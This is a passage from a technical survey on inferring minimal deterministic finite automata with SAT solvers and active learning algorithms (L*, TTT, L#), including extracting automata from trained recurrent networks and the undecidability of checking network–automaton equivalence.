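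To express this in clauses, they define the parent of state j as the lowest-numbered state with an arrow to j. Every state except the first must have a parent with a smaller number. The parent of state j + 1 cannot have a smaller number than the parent of state j. If states j and j + 1 have the same parent, the arrow to j must carry the earlier symbol. In the three-state DFA above, states 2 and 3 both have parent 1, so the arrow from 1 on a must go to 2. Swapping the numbers 2 and 3 would violate this clause.

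Both methods fix how the states are numbered, so a program can't use them together. Ulyantsev and colleagues, whose tool is called DFA-Inductor, compared them on random samples with two symbols and 50 words for each state of the DFA that generated the labels. With ten states, the clique method took 158 seconds on average and breadth-first numbering took 80. With thirteen states, they took 1,146 and 196 seconds. From fourteen states on, the clique method solved fewer than half of the samples within an hour, while breadth-first numbering averaged 903 seconds with twenty states.

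The gain is especially large when no solution exists, because the solver then has to rule out the whole search space. On a variant of the problem that tolerates a few wrong labels, the same researchers gave the solver samples that no five-state DFA could fit. With 1% of the labels wrong, the solver took an average of 257 seconds to prove this without symmetry breaking and 12 seconds with breadth-first numbering.

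The numbering clauses become a problem for large automata, since there are on the order of k³ of them. Zakirzyanov, Morgado and colleagues reduced this to the order of k² times the number of symbols in *Efficient Symmetry Breaking for SAT-based Minimum DFA Inference*. They also used the fact that a high-numbered state can't be close to the start. With two symbols, one step from the start can reach only states 1 to 3, and two steps only states 1 to 7. A tree node at depth one therefore can't have colour 4 or higher, so the program can set the variables for those colours to false in advance.

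### Listing every smallest automaton

Breadth-first numbering also makes it practical to find all the minimal consistent DFAs instead of just one. When the solver finds a DFA, the program adds a clause that forbids that set of arrows and lets the solver continue. Without symmetry breaking, the solver would return each DFA k! times under different numberings.

Anyone who wants to explain a network should probably list all the minimal DFAs for a sample more often than people do. Ulyantsev and colleagues generated 100 random samples from ten-state DFAs at each of three sample sizes. More than one minimal DFA fit 99 of the samples with 50 words, 43 of those with 100 words, and 12 of those with 250 words. An incremental solver, which reuses work from one solution to the next, took between 5 and 14 seconds on average to list them all.

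These figures understate the ambiguity. To keep the list short, the method turns every arrow that the sample does not use into a loop. Once it finds a DFA, it also excludes all others with the same arrows, even if their accepting states differ. For the five words, it would list four automata instead of fifteen. That is reasonable for counting transition structures, but finding the words whose labels the sample does not determine also requires considering the other targets for unused arrows and the other possible choices of accepting states.

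### Clauses the solver could do without

The four families of clauses already define the problem. Heule and Verwer add four more that follow from them, or at least exclude no solution:

| Redundant clauses | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(v,j), for i < j | A node has at most one colour | 24 |
| y(a,i,1) ∨ … ∨ y(a,i,k) | A state has at least one arrow for each symbol | 6 |
| ¬x(u,i) ∨ ¬y(a,i,j) ∨ x(v,j), where a leads from u to v | A parent's colour and the arrow from it determine the child's colour | 63 |
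| ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,i), for each conflicting pair v, w | Conflicting nodes have different colours | 30 |

With these, exactly 90 assignments satisfy the formula for the five words at k = 3, because the states of each of the fifteen automata can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. Fixing the colours of ε, a and b reduces the number of assignments to fifteen.

Redundant clauses help a solver find consequences sooner. The solver guesses a value, works out what that value forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. With only the core clauses, it has to trace the suffix bb through the tree each time it tries to give ε and a the same colour. The clause for that conflicting pair rules out the attempt immediately.

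The redundant clauses made the formula about four times as large on benchmark samples, as Heule and Verwer found in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, an earlier version of the work. But their program needed these clauses to beat the best searches built on EDSM on the hardest samples. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, saw a stronger effect with an SMT solver, a relative of a SAT solver that also handles functions. Without the clauses about conflicting nodes, their program became impractical from twelve states on.

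### Giving the solver a smaller tree

The number of clauses grows with the size of the tree. Heule and Verwer tried their program on the problems of the Abbadingo competition. Even the smallest problem has a tree with 12,796 nodes, which produced 77.7 million clauses. Solvers at the time could handle about 5 million.

They got around this by letting EDSM perform the first few merges and then encoding the partly merged automaton instead of the tree. The limit was about 5,000 states, and the smallest problems shrank to that size after about a dozen merges. This combination of merging and SAT solving, known as DFASAT, solved the first four problems of the competition. An adapted version won StaMinA, a later competition on learning models of software.

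If states are merged before the solver runs, the result is no longer guaranteed to be the smallest DFA for the sample. The solver still finds the smallest DFA compatible with the early merges, but a wrong merge can exclude the true minimum. In the earlier example, RPNI merged aa with ε and ended with four states, although three were enough. A solver that started from that merge would report that no three-state DFA exists, which is true for the merged tree but not for the sample. EDSM performs the merges with the most evidence first, so its early mistakes should be rare, but the solver cannot detect them.

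DFAMiner, a tool by Dell'Erba and colleagues, shrinks the tree without this risk. It merges two nodes only if everything below them is identical, including which nodes have no label. The result is the smallest automaton with three kinds of state (accepting, rejecting and "don't care") that represents exactly the labels in the sample. DFAMiner can build this automaton without first building the tree. It reads the words in alphabetical order, so a branch is complete once a word leaves it, and its nodes can then be merged. For the family of samples whose tree has 3,369,694 nodes, the three-valued automaton has 747.

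These merges complicate the colouring. In the five-word tree, bb and abaa are both positive and have no children, so they become one node. But in some of the fifteen minimal DFAs, bb leads to E and abaa leads to A, so the merged node needs two colours. DFAMiner therefore allows several colours per node and omits the core clause that derives an arrow from the colours of a parent and its child. Instead, it uses the third redundant clause in the table above, which is optional in Heule and Verwer's encoding but required here, to carry colours forward from parent to child.

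Researchers have since extended the approach to other kinds of automata. A version presented at VMCAI (2026), a conference on program verification, handles real-time automata, whose behaviour also depends on how much time passes between symbols.

### Several small automata instead of one

A language that combines several conditions can need a large DFA even when each condition is simple. Tomita's grammar 5 needs four states because its DFA must track whether the number of 0s is even and whether the number of 1s is even. Two DFAs with two states each, one for the 0s and one for the 1s, can recognize the same language if a word is accepted only when both accept it. That is still four states in total, but if six symbols must each occur an even number of times, a single DFA needs 2⁶ = 64 states, while six small ones need twelve in total.

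Lauffer and colleagues showed in 2022 how to find such decompositions with a SAT solver, and their method is part of the tool dfa-identify. The formula has a separate set of x, y and z variables for each DFA. Every DFA must accept every positive word, and each negative word must be rejected by at least one DFA.

Meng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, replaced the prefix tree in this method with a three-valued automaton. They could not use DFAMiner's, because it may merge negative words that different DFAs have to reject. For grammar 5, the words 0 and 1 are both negative, but the DFA for the 0s rejects only the word 0, and the DFA for the 1s rejects only the word 1. If the two words share a node, the formula cannot distinguish them, and Meng and colleagues saw the solver return decompositions that did not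 fit the sample. So they keep a separate node for each negative word. For the family of samples just mentioned, this gives 443,763 nodes, which is far more than 747 but about an eighth of the number in the prefix tree.

The new method was much faster. With ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory for each sample, it found a decomposition into four DFAs for all 1,090 samples over four symbols. The older method found one for only 85 and usually ran out of memory.

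The meaning of "smallest" is less clear with several DFAs. Lauffer and colleagues fix the number of DFAs and look for a decomposition in which none can shrink unless another grows. Meng and colleagues also propose minimising the total number of states, breaking ties in favour of the more even split. By this rule, the two parity automata rank ahead of the single four-state DFA for grammar 5. The program tries every way of dividing the total among DFAs, which limits the problems it can solve. The solutions it found had at most ten states in total, and with ten symbols it solved 783 of 1,210 samples within ten minutes.

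A decomposition is attractive for explaining a network because each small DFA can be read as one condition. But the solver finds the split that needs the fewest states, and the network may not divide the task that way.

### How far exact search reaches

The size of the automaton that the exact method can find depends heavily on the sample. Heule and Verwer tested their program mainly on 810 samples from random DFAs with 4 to 21 states. It solved each one within 200 seconds on a single Pentium 4 processor. Two searches based on EDSM did too, and were faster on average. Only the older encoding, without the y variables, did not solve them all.

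Dell'Erba and colleagues got much worse results in 2024, even with newer hardware and a newer solver. For each size, they drew 100 random samples over two symbols, with 50 words per state, and allowed 20 minutes per sample. The table gives the percentage of samples that each tool solved.

| States in the generating DFA | DFA-Inductor | dfa-identify | DFAMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
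| 13 | 74 | 82 | 97 |
| 14 | 19 | 23 | 69 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 34 |
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Between 13 and 16 states, success collapses. The trees hardly change over this range, growing from about 1,800 nodes to about 2,200, so the cause must be the number of colours. DFAMiner's average time rose from 17 seconds at ten states to 59, 162 and 419 at the next three sizes, so each extra state multiplied it by about three. DFAMiner was about three times as fast as its rivals, and that bought roughly one more state. (A variant that builds separate automata for the positive and the negative words did slightly better at fourteen states, with 76%. A later DFA-Inductor with the tighter numbering clauses was usually slower than DFAMiner, though it solved a few fourteen-state samples on which DFAMiner ran out of time.)

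Samples from 21-state DFAs were easy in 2010, yet newer tools fail on samples from 16-state DFAs. According to Laumen and colleagues, each sample in the older benchmark consists of 20 random words of length 30 and all their prefixes, each with its label. The resulting tree has at most 601 nodes, all labelled. In the newer samples only about a third of the nodes have labels, so the solver finds most conflicts between nodes only when it is deep into its search. This probably explains most of the difference. Extraction can benefit from full labelling too, because a recurrent network can label every prefix.

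In 2016, Ulyantsev and colleagues' DFA-Inductor took an average of 903 seconds on samples from twenty-state DFAs. In Dell'Erba and colleagues' test, a later version of the tool solved almost no samples from sixteen-state DFAs, even though the number of words per state was the same. The two groups may have drawn words of different lengths. It is best not to compare times from different papers.

Laumen and colleagues report the most recent figures on the older benchmark. Their program handles a harder task, in which it requests labels as it needs them instead of receiving the whole sample at the start. It solved 1,805 of 1,900 samples within 200 seconds each, including 89 of 95 from DFAs with 20 states and 54 of 95 from DFAs with 23 states. Its closest predecessor solved 1,073. In *DeepDFA*, training a relaxed, probabilistic version of an automaton worked better than an exact SAT method when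 the target had more than 20 states.

In practice, SAT solvers can currently find the smallest automaton up to around 14 or 15 states when a random sample labels only whole words, and a little over 20 when it labels all the prefixes too. The number of words matters much less, as long as the three-valued automaton stays small. Dell'Erba and colleagues found a nine-state DFA for a sample of 43 billion words that came from parity games, a kind of infinite game studied in verification. The three-valued automaton for that sample had only 4,348 states, and the team also added some constraints specific to the problem.

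These limits matter less when the goal is explanation, because a person can hardly follow a diagram with more than fifteen states. The search is fast for automata the size of those for Tomita's grammars, with DFAMiner averaging 0.05 seconds on 250 words from five-state DFAs. But if the labels come from a network that has learned a five-state language imperfectly, a few dozen scattered errors in the sample can make the smallest consistent DFA far too large for a solver to find.

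## Learning an automaton by asking questions

A SAT solver has to work with the sample it is given, and much of the difficulty comes from missing labels. Someone who can run the network can get those labels by running it on the missing words. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L* (pronounced "L star"), an algorithm that chooses which words to ask about and finds the minimal DFA of any regular language with a polynomial number of questions.

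### The teacher and the table

Angluin describes learning as a game between a learner, who wants to identify a regular language L, and a teacher, who knows it. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether a given word is in L.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA, the hypothesis, accepts exactly L. The teacher answers yes or returns a counterexample, which can be any word that the hypothesis labels wrongly.

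Weiss and colleagues were apparently the first to use a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Answering a membership query then takes one run of the network. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer, because nobody has a finite list of the network's states to compare with the hypothesis.

Leucker's *Learning meets Verification* describes the algorithm using a set U of prefixes and a set V of suffixes, which both start with only the empty word ε. The observation table has a row for each prefix in U and for each of these prefixes extended by one symbol, and a column for each suffix in V. The cell in row u and column v holds the label of the word uv, + or −, which the learner gets from a membership query.

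Prefixes with the same row are candidates for the same state. Before the learner can turn rows into a DFA, the table must have two properties:

- It is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some prefix in U. Otherwise some arrow would have no state to lead to. To repair this, the learner moves the extended prefix into U.
- It is consistent if any two prefixes in U with the same row still have the same row after any one symbol a. Otherwise one state would need two arrows for a. If the rows after a differ in the column v, the learner adds the suffix av to V, which gives the two prefixes different rows.

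Once the table is closed and consistent, each distinct row in U becomes a state. The row of ε is the initial state, a row is accepting if it has + in the column ε, and the transition from the row of u on symbol a leads to the row of ua.

### Three hypotheses for Tomita's grammar 5

The target is again the set of words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The learner asks about ε, 0 and 1 and gets +, − and −. The table is not closed, because no prefix in U has the row −. The learner moves 0 into U and asks about 00 and 01:

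| Prefix | In U | ε | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | + | A |
| 0 | yes | − | B |
| 1 | no | − | B |
| 00 | no | + | A |
| 01 | no | − | B |

This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a DFA with two states. Both symbols lead from A to B. From B, 0 leads back to A and 1 stays in B. The DFA rejects 11, which is in the language, so the teacher can return 11 as a counterexample. (It could also return 10, which the DFA wrongly accepts.)

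The learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to U, so U now also contains 1 and 11. The prefixes 0 and 1 both have the row −, but 00 is in the language and 10 is not. The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds the suffix 0:

| Prefix | In U | ε | 0 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | + | − | A |
| 0 | yes | − | + | B |
| 1 | yes | − | − | C |
| 11 | yes | + | − | A |
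| 00 | no | + | − | A |
| 01 | no | − | − | C |
| 10 | no | − | − | C |
| 110 | no | − | + | B |
| 111 | no | − | − | C |

The new hypothesis has three states. It labels every word of up to two symbols correctly, but it wrongly accepts 011, which has an odd number of 0s. On this word it moves from A to B to C and back to A.

With 011 and its prefixes in U, the prefixes 1 and 01 have the same row. After another 1 they become 11, which is in the language, and 011, which is not. The learner adds the suffix 1:

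| Prefix | In U | ε | 0 | 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | + | − | − | A |
| 0 | yes | − | + | − | B |
| 1 | yes | − | − | + | C |
| 01 | yes | − | − | − | D |
| 11 | yes | + | − | − | A |
| 011 | yes | − | + | − | B |
| 00 | no | + | − | − | A |
| 10 | no | − | − | − | D |
| 010 | no | − | − | + | C |
| 110 | no | − | + | − | B |
| 111 | no | − | − | + | C |
| 0110 | no | + | − | − | A |
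| 0111 | no | − | − | − | D |

The table now has four different rows, and the resulting DFA is the minimal DFA of grammar 5, so the teacher answers yes to the equivalence query. The table's 39 cells correspond to only 27 different words, so the whole run took 27 membership queries, in addition to three equivalence queries.

### Why the hypotheses are minimal and the questions few

Each hypothesis is a smallest DFA consistent with its table. Suppose U has r different rows. If two prefixes have different rows, the suffix of some column separates them, so every consistent DFA needs at least r states. The hypothesis has exactly r states.

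The hypothesis also fits every label in the table. Reading a prefix u leads to the state for its row. Induction on the length of a suffix v then shows that the hypothesis gives uv the label in the table, because the first symbol of v leads to the row of a longer prefix, and the rest of v is a shorter suffix that is also in V.

No other DFA with r states fits the table. In any such DFA, each state must reproduce a different one of the r rows, so the arrow labelled a from the state with the row of u must lead to the state with the row of ua. The five-word sample in the earlier example had fifteen smallest DFAs, whereas a closed and consistent table has only one. That DFA can still be wrong, as the two-state and three-state DFAs above were, even though each was the only smallest DFA for its table.

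Uniqueness limits the number of equivalence queries. A counterexample rules out the only DFA with r states that fitted the table. No smaller DFA fitted either, so the next hypothesis has at least r + 1 states. No hypothesis can have more states than the target's minimal DFA, because a suffix that separates two rows also separates the two prefixes in the target. If the minimal DFA has n states, the learner needs at most n equivalence queries, including the one that the teacher answers with yes.

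Leucker bounds the number of membership queries by counting the table's cells. Each new column increases the number of different rows, so there are at most n columns. Let k be the number of symbols and m the length of the longest counterexample. The counterexamples add at most about nm prefixes to U, and each prefix has k extensions, so there are on the order of knm rows. The bound is therefore O(kn²m). For the run above, kn²m is 2 × 16 × 3 = 96.

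When the teacher is a network, n is the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language the network actually accepts, including its mistakes, and L* continues until it has found all n states.

### Why choosing the words helps

With a fixed sample, two prefixes may have no labelled suffix in common, so the labels don't directly show whether the prefixes can share a state. The solver has to guess, and each guess constrains others. Finding the best combination of guesses is the NP-complete part. L* avoids this guessing by asking for every missing label in its table, so it can compare rows directly. In effect, it collects its own characteristic sample. For a language whose minimal automaton has four states over two symbols, all 127 words of up to six symbols would also determine the target, but the 27 words in the final table are enough.

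Membership queries alone would not achieve this polynomial bound. If a language contains only one word of 20 symbols, like a password, its minimal DFA has only 22 states, but a learner who can only try words may get more than a million negative answers before finding the right one. In L*, the first hypothesis is the DFA that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the password. The bound therefore depends partly on a teacher that can always find a counterexample if there is one, which is hard to guarantee when the teacher is a neural network.

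If the target language is not regular, L* is no longer guaranteed to finish, and its bounds on the number of queries no longer hold. For example, in the language of words with equally many 0s and 1s, no two of the prefixes 0, 00, 000 and so on are equivalent, so every hypothesis is wrong and the teacher can always supply another counterexample. Each counterexample still leads the learner to a new, larger hypothesis, which is a smallest DFA consistent with the membership queries so far. Weiss and colleagues rely on this property. Stopping early therefore gives a smallest DFA that classifies a known set of words correctly, but no guarantee about other words.

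### Fewer and shorter questions

L* handles counterexamples wastefully. It adds every prefix of a counterexample to U, and each prefix and its extensions need full rows. If the teacher returns a counterexample of 1,000 symbols, most of these rows probably duplicate existing ones.

Rivest and Schapire found a way to extract a single useful suffix instead. Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, describe the idea. The learner replaces longer and longer prefixes of the counterexample with the short prefix that stands for the same state in the hypothesis, and looks for the point where the label changes. Take the three-state hypothesis above and the counterexample 011, where ε, 0 and 1 stand for the states A, B and C:

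| Part already read | Prefix that stands for its state | Rest of the word | Word to ask about | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 011 | 011 | − |
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 011 | − |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 11 | + |
| 011 | ε | ε | ε | + |

Replacing the prefix 01 with 1 changes the label. The hypothesis puts these two prefixes in the same state, but appending 1 to each gives words with different labels, so the learner adds 1 to its set of suffixes and makes 01 a new state. The first and last labels always differ, so binary search finds such a change with about log₂ m queries.

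Van Heerdt notes in *Efficient Inference of Mealy Machines* that, with this shortcut, the intermediate hypotheses are no longer guaranteed to be minimal. The set V may contain a suffix without containing that suffix's own suffixes, and the induction above then fails. The hypothesis can have two states that behave identically although the table has different rows for them, so it contradicts labels that the learner already has. The final DFA is still correct, but this matters for extraction because someone who stops early can no longer count on having a smallest DFA for the queries so far.

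TTT, an algorithm from 2014, saves space and queries by replacing the table with a tree of suffixes. To find the state that a prefix leads to, the learner asks only about the suffixes on one path through the tree. For grammar 5, it could start with the suffix ε, where a positive answer means the state is A. If the answer is negative, the learner tries the suffix 0, where a positive answer means B. If that answer is also negative, it tries the suffix 1, which distinguishes C from D. Recognising A therefore takes one query instead of three. TTT also keeps only the essential part of each counterexample, which helps most when counterexamples are very long. *Learnlib 10 Years Later* (2025), a paper on a widely used library of learning algorithms, presents two newer algorithms based on the same idea, Lλ and TTTλ.

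L# ("L sharp") needs neither a table nor a tree of suffixes. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, store all answers in a prefix tree. Two nodes of the tree are apart if some suffix leads from them to different known answers. The learner maintains a basis, a set of nodes that are all apart from each other and therefore belong to different states. Each child of a basis node is either in the basis too or still needs to be matched with a basis node:

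1. If the child is apart from every basis node, it is a new state and joins the basis.
2. If it could still match two basis nodes, the learner takes a suffix that separates those two and asks about it from the child. Whatever the answer, it rules out at least one of the two.
3. Once every child has a match, the learner builds a hypothesis and compares it with the whole tree. Only a hypothesis that fits all earlier answers goes to the teacher.

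The comparison in the last step ensures that the hypothesis fits every answer so far, which Rivest and Schapire's shortcut does not guarantee. The hypothesis has as many states as the basis, and no machine consistent with the answers can have fewer. Vaandrager and colleagues state L# for Mealy machines, and Sanders adapts it to DFAs in *The Lsharp Algorithm for Deterministic Finite Automata*.

TTT and L# both need O(kn² + n log m) membership queries, where L* needs O(kn²m). With two symbols, ten states and a counterexample of 1,000 symbols, that is about 300 queries instead of 200,000, ignoring constant factors. Vaandrager and colleagues used L# to learn models of bank cards and of implementations of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states and 13 input symbols. It needed between one and four queries per arrow on average, which is close to the minimum. A version of L#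 that adapts each query to the answers received along the way was among the fastest algorithms on every model, while L* with Rivest and Schapire's shortcut was the slowest.

These differences nearly disappeared once Vaandrager and colleagues also counted the equivalence queries, which they had to approximate with random tests. Testing the hypotheses took far more input than building them, and better learning algorithms do little to reduce that testing.

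### Teachers who don't always know

Sometimes a teacher has no answer to a membership query, or either answer would do. This is common in program verification, where an automaton must accept some words and reject others, and the rest don't matter. The teacher then answers +, − or ?, and the learner looks for a DFA that accepts all the known positive words and rejects all the known negative ones. Instead of an equivalence query, the learner asks whether the hypothesis separates the two sets in this way.

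Laumen and colleagues give an example based on grammar 5. The positive words are those of grammar 5, and the negative words are all words of odd length. That leaves words such as 01, with an odd number of 0s and an odd number of 1s, for which the answer is ?. The rows for the four states become:

| Prefix | ε | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | + | − | − |
| 0 | − | + | ? |
| 1 | − | ? | + |
| 01 | ? | − | − |

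The rows of ε and 01 do not contradict each other in any column, and neither do those of 0 and 1. Two states are enough, one for words of even length and one for words of odd length. The smallest DFA has half as many states as before because the learner can fill in the blanks freely.

But a row with blanks can fit into more than one group. If the table had only the column ε, 01 could share a state with either ε or 0, although ε and 0 have opposite labels. The learner would have to choose, and the choice would limit where the arrows can go. This is the same colouring problem as in the prefix tree.

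*Inferring Network Invariants Automatically* (Grinchtein, Leucker and Piterman, 2006) therefore combined L* with a SAT solver to find a small automaton that covers the behaviour of any number of copies of a process running in parallel. The learner fills the table by queries as L* does, but with looser versions of closedness and consistency that ignore blanks. It then treats the table as a sample and uses the solver to find a smallest DFA consistent with it. If the teacher never answers ?, the method is as efficient as L*. On a standard protocol that prevents two processes from using a resource at the same time, it found a suitable automaton in about two seconds.

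No algorithm can avoid the hard search in general unless P = NP. Suppose a teacher has a finite sample, labels each word in it correctly, and answers ? for every other word. This teacher can easily check any hypothesis by running it on the sample. A learner that always found a smallest separating DFA in polynomial time could therefore find a smallest DFA consistent with any sample in polynomial time, which is an NP-hard problem. L* is efficient because the learner chooses the words and the teacher labels all of them.

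In *Learning Minimal Separating DFA's for Compositional Verification* (2009), Chen, Farzan and colleagues instead treated ? as a third label and learned a three-valued automaton in the style of L*, which takes only polynomially many queries. They then looked for a smallest DFA consistent with that automaton. Only this second step is computationally hard, and for it they used an older method for minimising incompletely specified machines. According to Laumen and colleagues, Leucker and Neider later suggested using SAT solving for this step. DFAMiner takes much the same approach to fixed samples, building a three-valued automaton and then using a SAT solver.

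The three-valued automaton can be much larger than the DFA the learner is meant to find. If the minimal DFAs of the positive and the negative words have 100 states each, the three-valued automaton can have nearly 10,000, even when a DFA with a handful of states would separate the two sets. More recent methods avoid learning it in full. Moeller, Wiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, use an SMT solver to fill the blanks in an L* table and keep a queue of alternative tables. Laumen and colleagues replace the table with the prefix tree of L#, which leaves more choice of what to ask next when many answers are "?". As in the search over fixed samples, they increase the number of states only when no DFA of the current size fits the tree, so the final DFA is as small as possible.

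Stan and colleagues use only one table and one SAT formula, which chooses the prefixes that will serve as states and fills the table's blanks at the same time. When the formula is unsatisfiable, the clauses responsible for the contradiction determine which prefixes to add. With ten minutes per problem, their program solved 98% of a set of separation problems in an average of 6 seconds, compared with 96% and 24 seconds for Moeller and colleagues' program. Stan and colleagues' program doesn't always return the smallest DFA. That hardly matters for proving a system safe, where any separating automaton will do, but it is a drawback when people have to read the result.

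An RNN acceptor labels every word, so a learner that queries one never gets blanks. The person running the extraction could still introduce some, for instance by answering ? for strings that never occur as real inputs. The resulting DFA might be much smaller, but it would no longer describe the network on those strings.

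## Checking a proposed automaton against a network

A membership query takes one run of the trained network, but an equivalence query requires checking that the network and the proposed automaton agree on every word. A program can check two DFAs by walking through both in parallel, one symbol at a time, until it has covered every reachable pair of states. If one of the machines is a network, each new word may lead to a hidden vector that no earlier word has reached, so the walk may never end.

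### What no algorithm can decide

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for one class of networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network and an automaton agree on all words.

The networks in this class have a single hidden layer, rational weights and the update h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + b), where the vector b depends on the current symbol and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. After each prefix, the network outputs probabilities instead of a label, one for each possible next symbol and one for the end of the word. The weight of a word is the product of the probabilities given to its successive symbols and to its end. The automata in the theorem have probabilities on their arrows and assign weights to words in the same way.

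The proof relies on Siegelmann and Sontag's result that such a network can simulate any Turing machine. Two stacks of bits are enough memory for a Turing machine, and one hidden unit can hold a stack as a number, with one bit in each base-4 digit after the point. A separate halting unit stays at 0 while the machine runs and changes to 1 when the machine halts.

Marzouk and de la Higuera use an alphabet with a single symbol, a, and connect the halting unit to the output for a. As long as this unit is 0, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the word. A word of n symbols then has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as in an automaton with one state. If the Turing machine halts, the probability of another a rises to 2/3, and the network no longer matches the automaton. An algorithm that could always determine whether the two match could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine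 halts, which is impossible.

The same construction works for an RNN acceptor with this update and a classifier that accepts exactly when the halting unit is 1. If the machine never halts, the network accepts no word, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects every word.

No algorithm can therefore compute a distance between these networks and automata, because a distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. If only words of up to m symbols matter, the problem is decidable but can still take time exponential in the number of digits of m. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence is also undecidable for other activation functions, such as tanh.

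The undecidability proof relies on hidden values that gain digits as the stacks grow. A network on a real computer has finite precision, so a program could in principle compare it with the hypothesis state by state, but the network has far too many possible states for this to be practical.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove a hardness result that covers finite precision, LSTMs and GRUs. For networks whose word weights add up to 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton give some word up to a given length weights that differ by more than a given amount. However, the network in this proof has no memory and gives all words of the same length the same weight. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which is nondeterministic, so the proof doesn't show that comparing a trained network with a small DFA is hard.

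In practice, people replace the equivalence query with a search for a counterexample and accept the hypothesis if they find none, so it matters where they search.

### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition of the hidden states

Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to guide the search. They divide the space of hidden vectors into cells and treat each cell as a state, much as Omlin and Giles did. But they start with a single cell and split cells only when the comparison with the hypothesis requires it. An equivalence query works as follows:

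1. Start from the network's initial vector and the hypothesis's initial state, and read the same symbols in both. For each cell, record which hypothesis state the DFA was in when the network first reached the cell. Explore further only from new cells.
2. If the network and the hypothesis label a prefix differently, return this prefix to L* as a counterexample.
3. If the network reaches an old cell while the DFA is in a different state from the recorded one, find a suffix that separates the two states. One exists because the hypothesis is minimal. Append it to both words that led to the cell and run the network on the results. If the hypothesis mislabels either word, return that word as a counterexample.
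4. If the hypothesis labels both words correctly, the network treats the two prefixes differently even though they share a cell. Split the cell and start the exploration again.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

The program splits a cell by training a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts the boundary between two groups of points as far from both as it can. Here the two groups are the vector that caused the conflict and vectors that reached the cell earlier. Each split adds one cell, however many hidden units the network has, whereas a finer grid multiplies the number of cells. If the SVM fails to separate some of the vectors, a later conflict can trigger another split. The program keeps the partition from one equivalence query to the next.

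This search can miss a counterexample. Suppose a network has learned Tomita's grammar 5 perfectly and is compared with the first hypothesis that L* proposed for this grammar. In that hypothesis, both symbols lead from A to B, 0 leads from B back to A, and 1 stays in B. At first, ε and 0 share the only cell, but the DFA is in A after ε and in B after 0. The network accepts ε and rejects 0, as the hypothesis predicts, so the program splits the cell. If the new boundary happens to group the vectors for 1 and 01 with the one for 0, and the vector for 00 with the one for ε, the program checks 0, 1, 00 and 01, finds no conflict and accepts the hypothesis. The cells now form the same two-state automaton as the hypothesis, and both reject 11, which the network accepts. The program never tried 11 because 1 led to a cell it had already visited.

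As Weiss and colleagues point out, the partition and the hypothesis can therefore agree without either matching the network. They take two precautions against accepting a small, wrong DFA too early. They make the first split along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 cells at once. They also test extra words before accepting a hypothesis. For the regular languages below, these were 100 random words of up to ten symbols.

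If time runs out, the program returns the latest L* hypothesis. Weiss and colleagues found that this hypothesis was usually more accurate than the automaton formed by the cells.

### 180 networks trained on random automata

On the Tomita grammars, this method extracted the correct DFA from each of seven GRU networks in under a second. Weiss and colleagues then tried larger languages, using 30 random minimal DFAs, ten for each of three sizes: five states with three symbols, five states with five symbols, and ten states with three symbols. For each DFA, they trained three GRUs and three LSTMs with 50, 100 and 500 hidden units, for a total of 180 networks. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

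They ran two older white-box methods on the same networks. The first was Omlin and Giles's grid method, with only two intervals per dimension and a 500-second limit. The second was k-means clustering, with seven values of k from 1 to 31. Of the DFAs from clustering, they kept the one that agreed best with the network on the test set.

The table shows average results on random words of 100 symbols, for targets with a three-symbol alphabet. The grid method often ran out of time and returned DFAs with missing arrows, so its column gives coverage, the percentage of words that the DFA could read to the end. The other columns give the percentage of words on which the DFA and the network agreed.

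| Network and hidden units | States in target | Weiss and colleagues' method | Same method without precautions | k-means | Grid: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 5 | 100 | 63 | 85 | 100 |
| LSTM, 500 | 5 | 100 | 63 | 86 | 42 |
| LSTM, 50 | 10 | 88 | 65 | 65 | 44 |
| LSTM, 100 | 10 | 99 | 57 | 75 | 32 |
| LSTM, 500 | 10 | 100 | 54 | 89 | 0 |
| GRU, 50 | 5 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| GRU, 500 | 5 | 100 | 66 | 100 | 13 |
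| GRU, 50 | 10 | 92 | 54 | 84 | 27 |
| GRU, 100 | 10 | 100 | 54 | 94 | 34 |
| GRU, 500 | 10 | 100 | 59 | 99 | 0 |

When the networks made no errors on the test set, the new method's DFAs agreed with them on nearly every word, including words of 1,000 symbols. The two rows with 88% and 92% are for networks that reached only 91% and 94% accuracy on the test set. Their extracted DFAs had 68 and 76 states on average, although the target had ten, because L* also fits the network's mistakes.

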